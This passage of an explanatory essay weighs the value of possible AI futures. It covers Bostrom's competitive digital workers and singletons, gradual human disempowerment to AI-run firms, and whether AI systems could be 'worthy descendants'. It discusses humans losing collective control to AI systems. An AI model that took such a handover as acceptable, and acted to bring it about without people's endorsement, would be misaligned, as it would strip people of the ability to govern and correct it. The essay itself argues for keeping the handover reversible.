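Bostrom also imagined conscious workers who do nothing but dull, repetitive work, because humour, friendship and play no longer help anyone compete. He argued that these activities might not survive even as signals of ability. Having time for poetry can show that a person has ability to spare, but a future employer could hire an auditor to inspect a worker's abilities directly, which would be cheaper than relying on such signals.

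Competition could make even happy workers poor. Suppose an economy doubles in size every year and each software worker copies itself once a month. After a year there are 4,096 times as many workers and twice as much income, so the average income per worker falls to 1/2,048 of what it was. No welfare system could keep up with that growth. People who already own property might stay rich, since they need not share it with the newcomers, but only if their property rights hold.

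No single firm or country could prevent this by restraining its own copies, since others would continue. Bostrom therefore concluded that, if competition does favour such outcomes, only a singleton could steer away from them. He presented them as possibilities and advised readers to be agnostic about whether they would occur. His argument still gives the best reason, on grounds of value, to prefer one power to many, because a singleton could choose to protect things that competition does not reward, though it might choose not to.

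Whether the workers would suffer is a separate question. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an extract from *Superintelligence*, warns against answering it by imagining how we would feel if we never saw our families again, because the workers would be minds that competition had selected for the job. They might love the work or be miserable in ways that made them productive.

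### Comfortable people without power

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers, combines several of these worries in its profile of gradual disempowerment. It says the future could lose most of its value if AI systems without experiences replaced people, or if digital agents competed so fiercely that little else survived. But it accepts that some kinds of disempowerment could look like a utopia, with people flourishing under benevolent AI, and that humanity might choose to leave the future to AI systems it considered worthy descendants. It objects to a handover that happens by accident, in a way "few of us would endorse".

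This objection applies even if people live well. Suppose AI-run firms keep everyone healthy, housed and entertained, but nothing people vote for or buy affects how the economy develops. On some views nothing is wrong, because everyone's life is going well, while on others people have lost something important even if they never notice. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any time. The people in this example depend on the firms in the same way.

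Ordinary citizens can together remove a government, even though one vote among 50 million almost never decides an election. In the pleasant economy, they would lose that collective power and couldn't remove anything even if they all agreed. Davidson's case for leaving decisions to aligned AI resolves this problem only if people can take the decisions back.

Much of the disagreement about value mixes questions of fact with questions of morality, and the two need different kinds of answers.

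| Dispute | Question of fact | Moral question |
|---|---|---|
| Is one power safer than many? | How many disasters can one actor cause alone? | How much risk of tyranny is worth accepting to stop a race? |
| Are AI systems worthy heirs? | Do they have experiences? | Does a system with goals but no experiences matter for its own sake? |
| Is a fully competitive economy bad? | Would its workers enjoy their lives? | Are a trillion barely good lives better than a billion rich ones? |
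| Is comfort without power enough? | Would the comfort last? | Does self-government matter in itself? |

Bostrom and Barnett, for example, could agree on every fact and still disagree about what matters. Neither thinks a mind must be biological to count morally. Barnett emphasises whether AI systems are sophisticated agents with aims of their own, while Bostrom thinks a world without consciousness has no value, however cleverly its machines pursue their aims. If an experiment somehow detected consciousness in AI, it would remove much of Bostrom's worry about an economy with no conscious beings, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks people have a right to govern themselves.

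Someone unsure about the moral questions has a reason to prefer a slow handover that people could still reverse. People can share power with AI systems later if the systems turn out to have moral standing, but people who have already given up control may be unable to get it back if the systems turn out to feel nothing. Delay could still wrong the AI systems if they have interests that matter, because firms will go on owning them, copying them and switching them off while people wait to find out.
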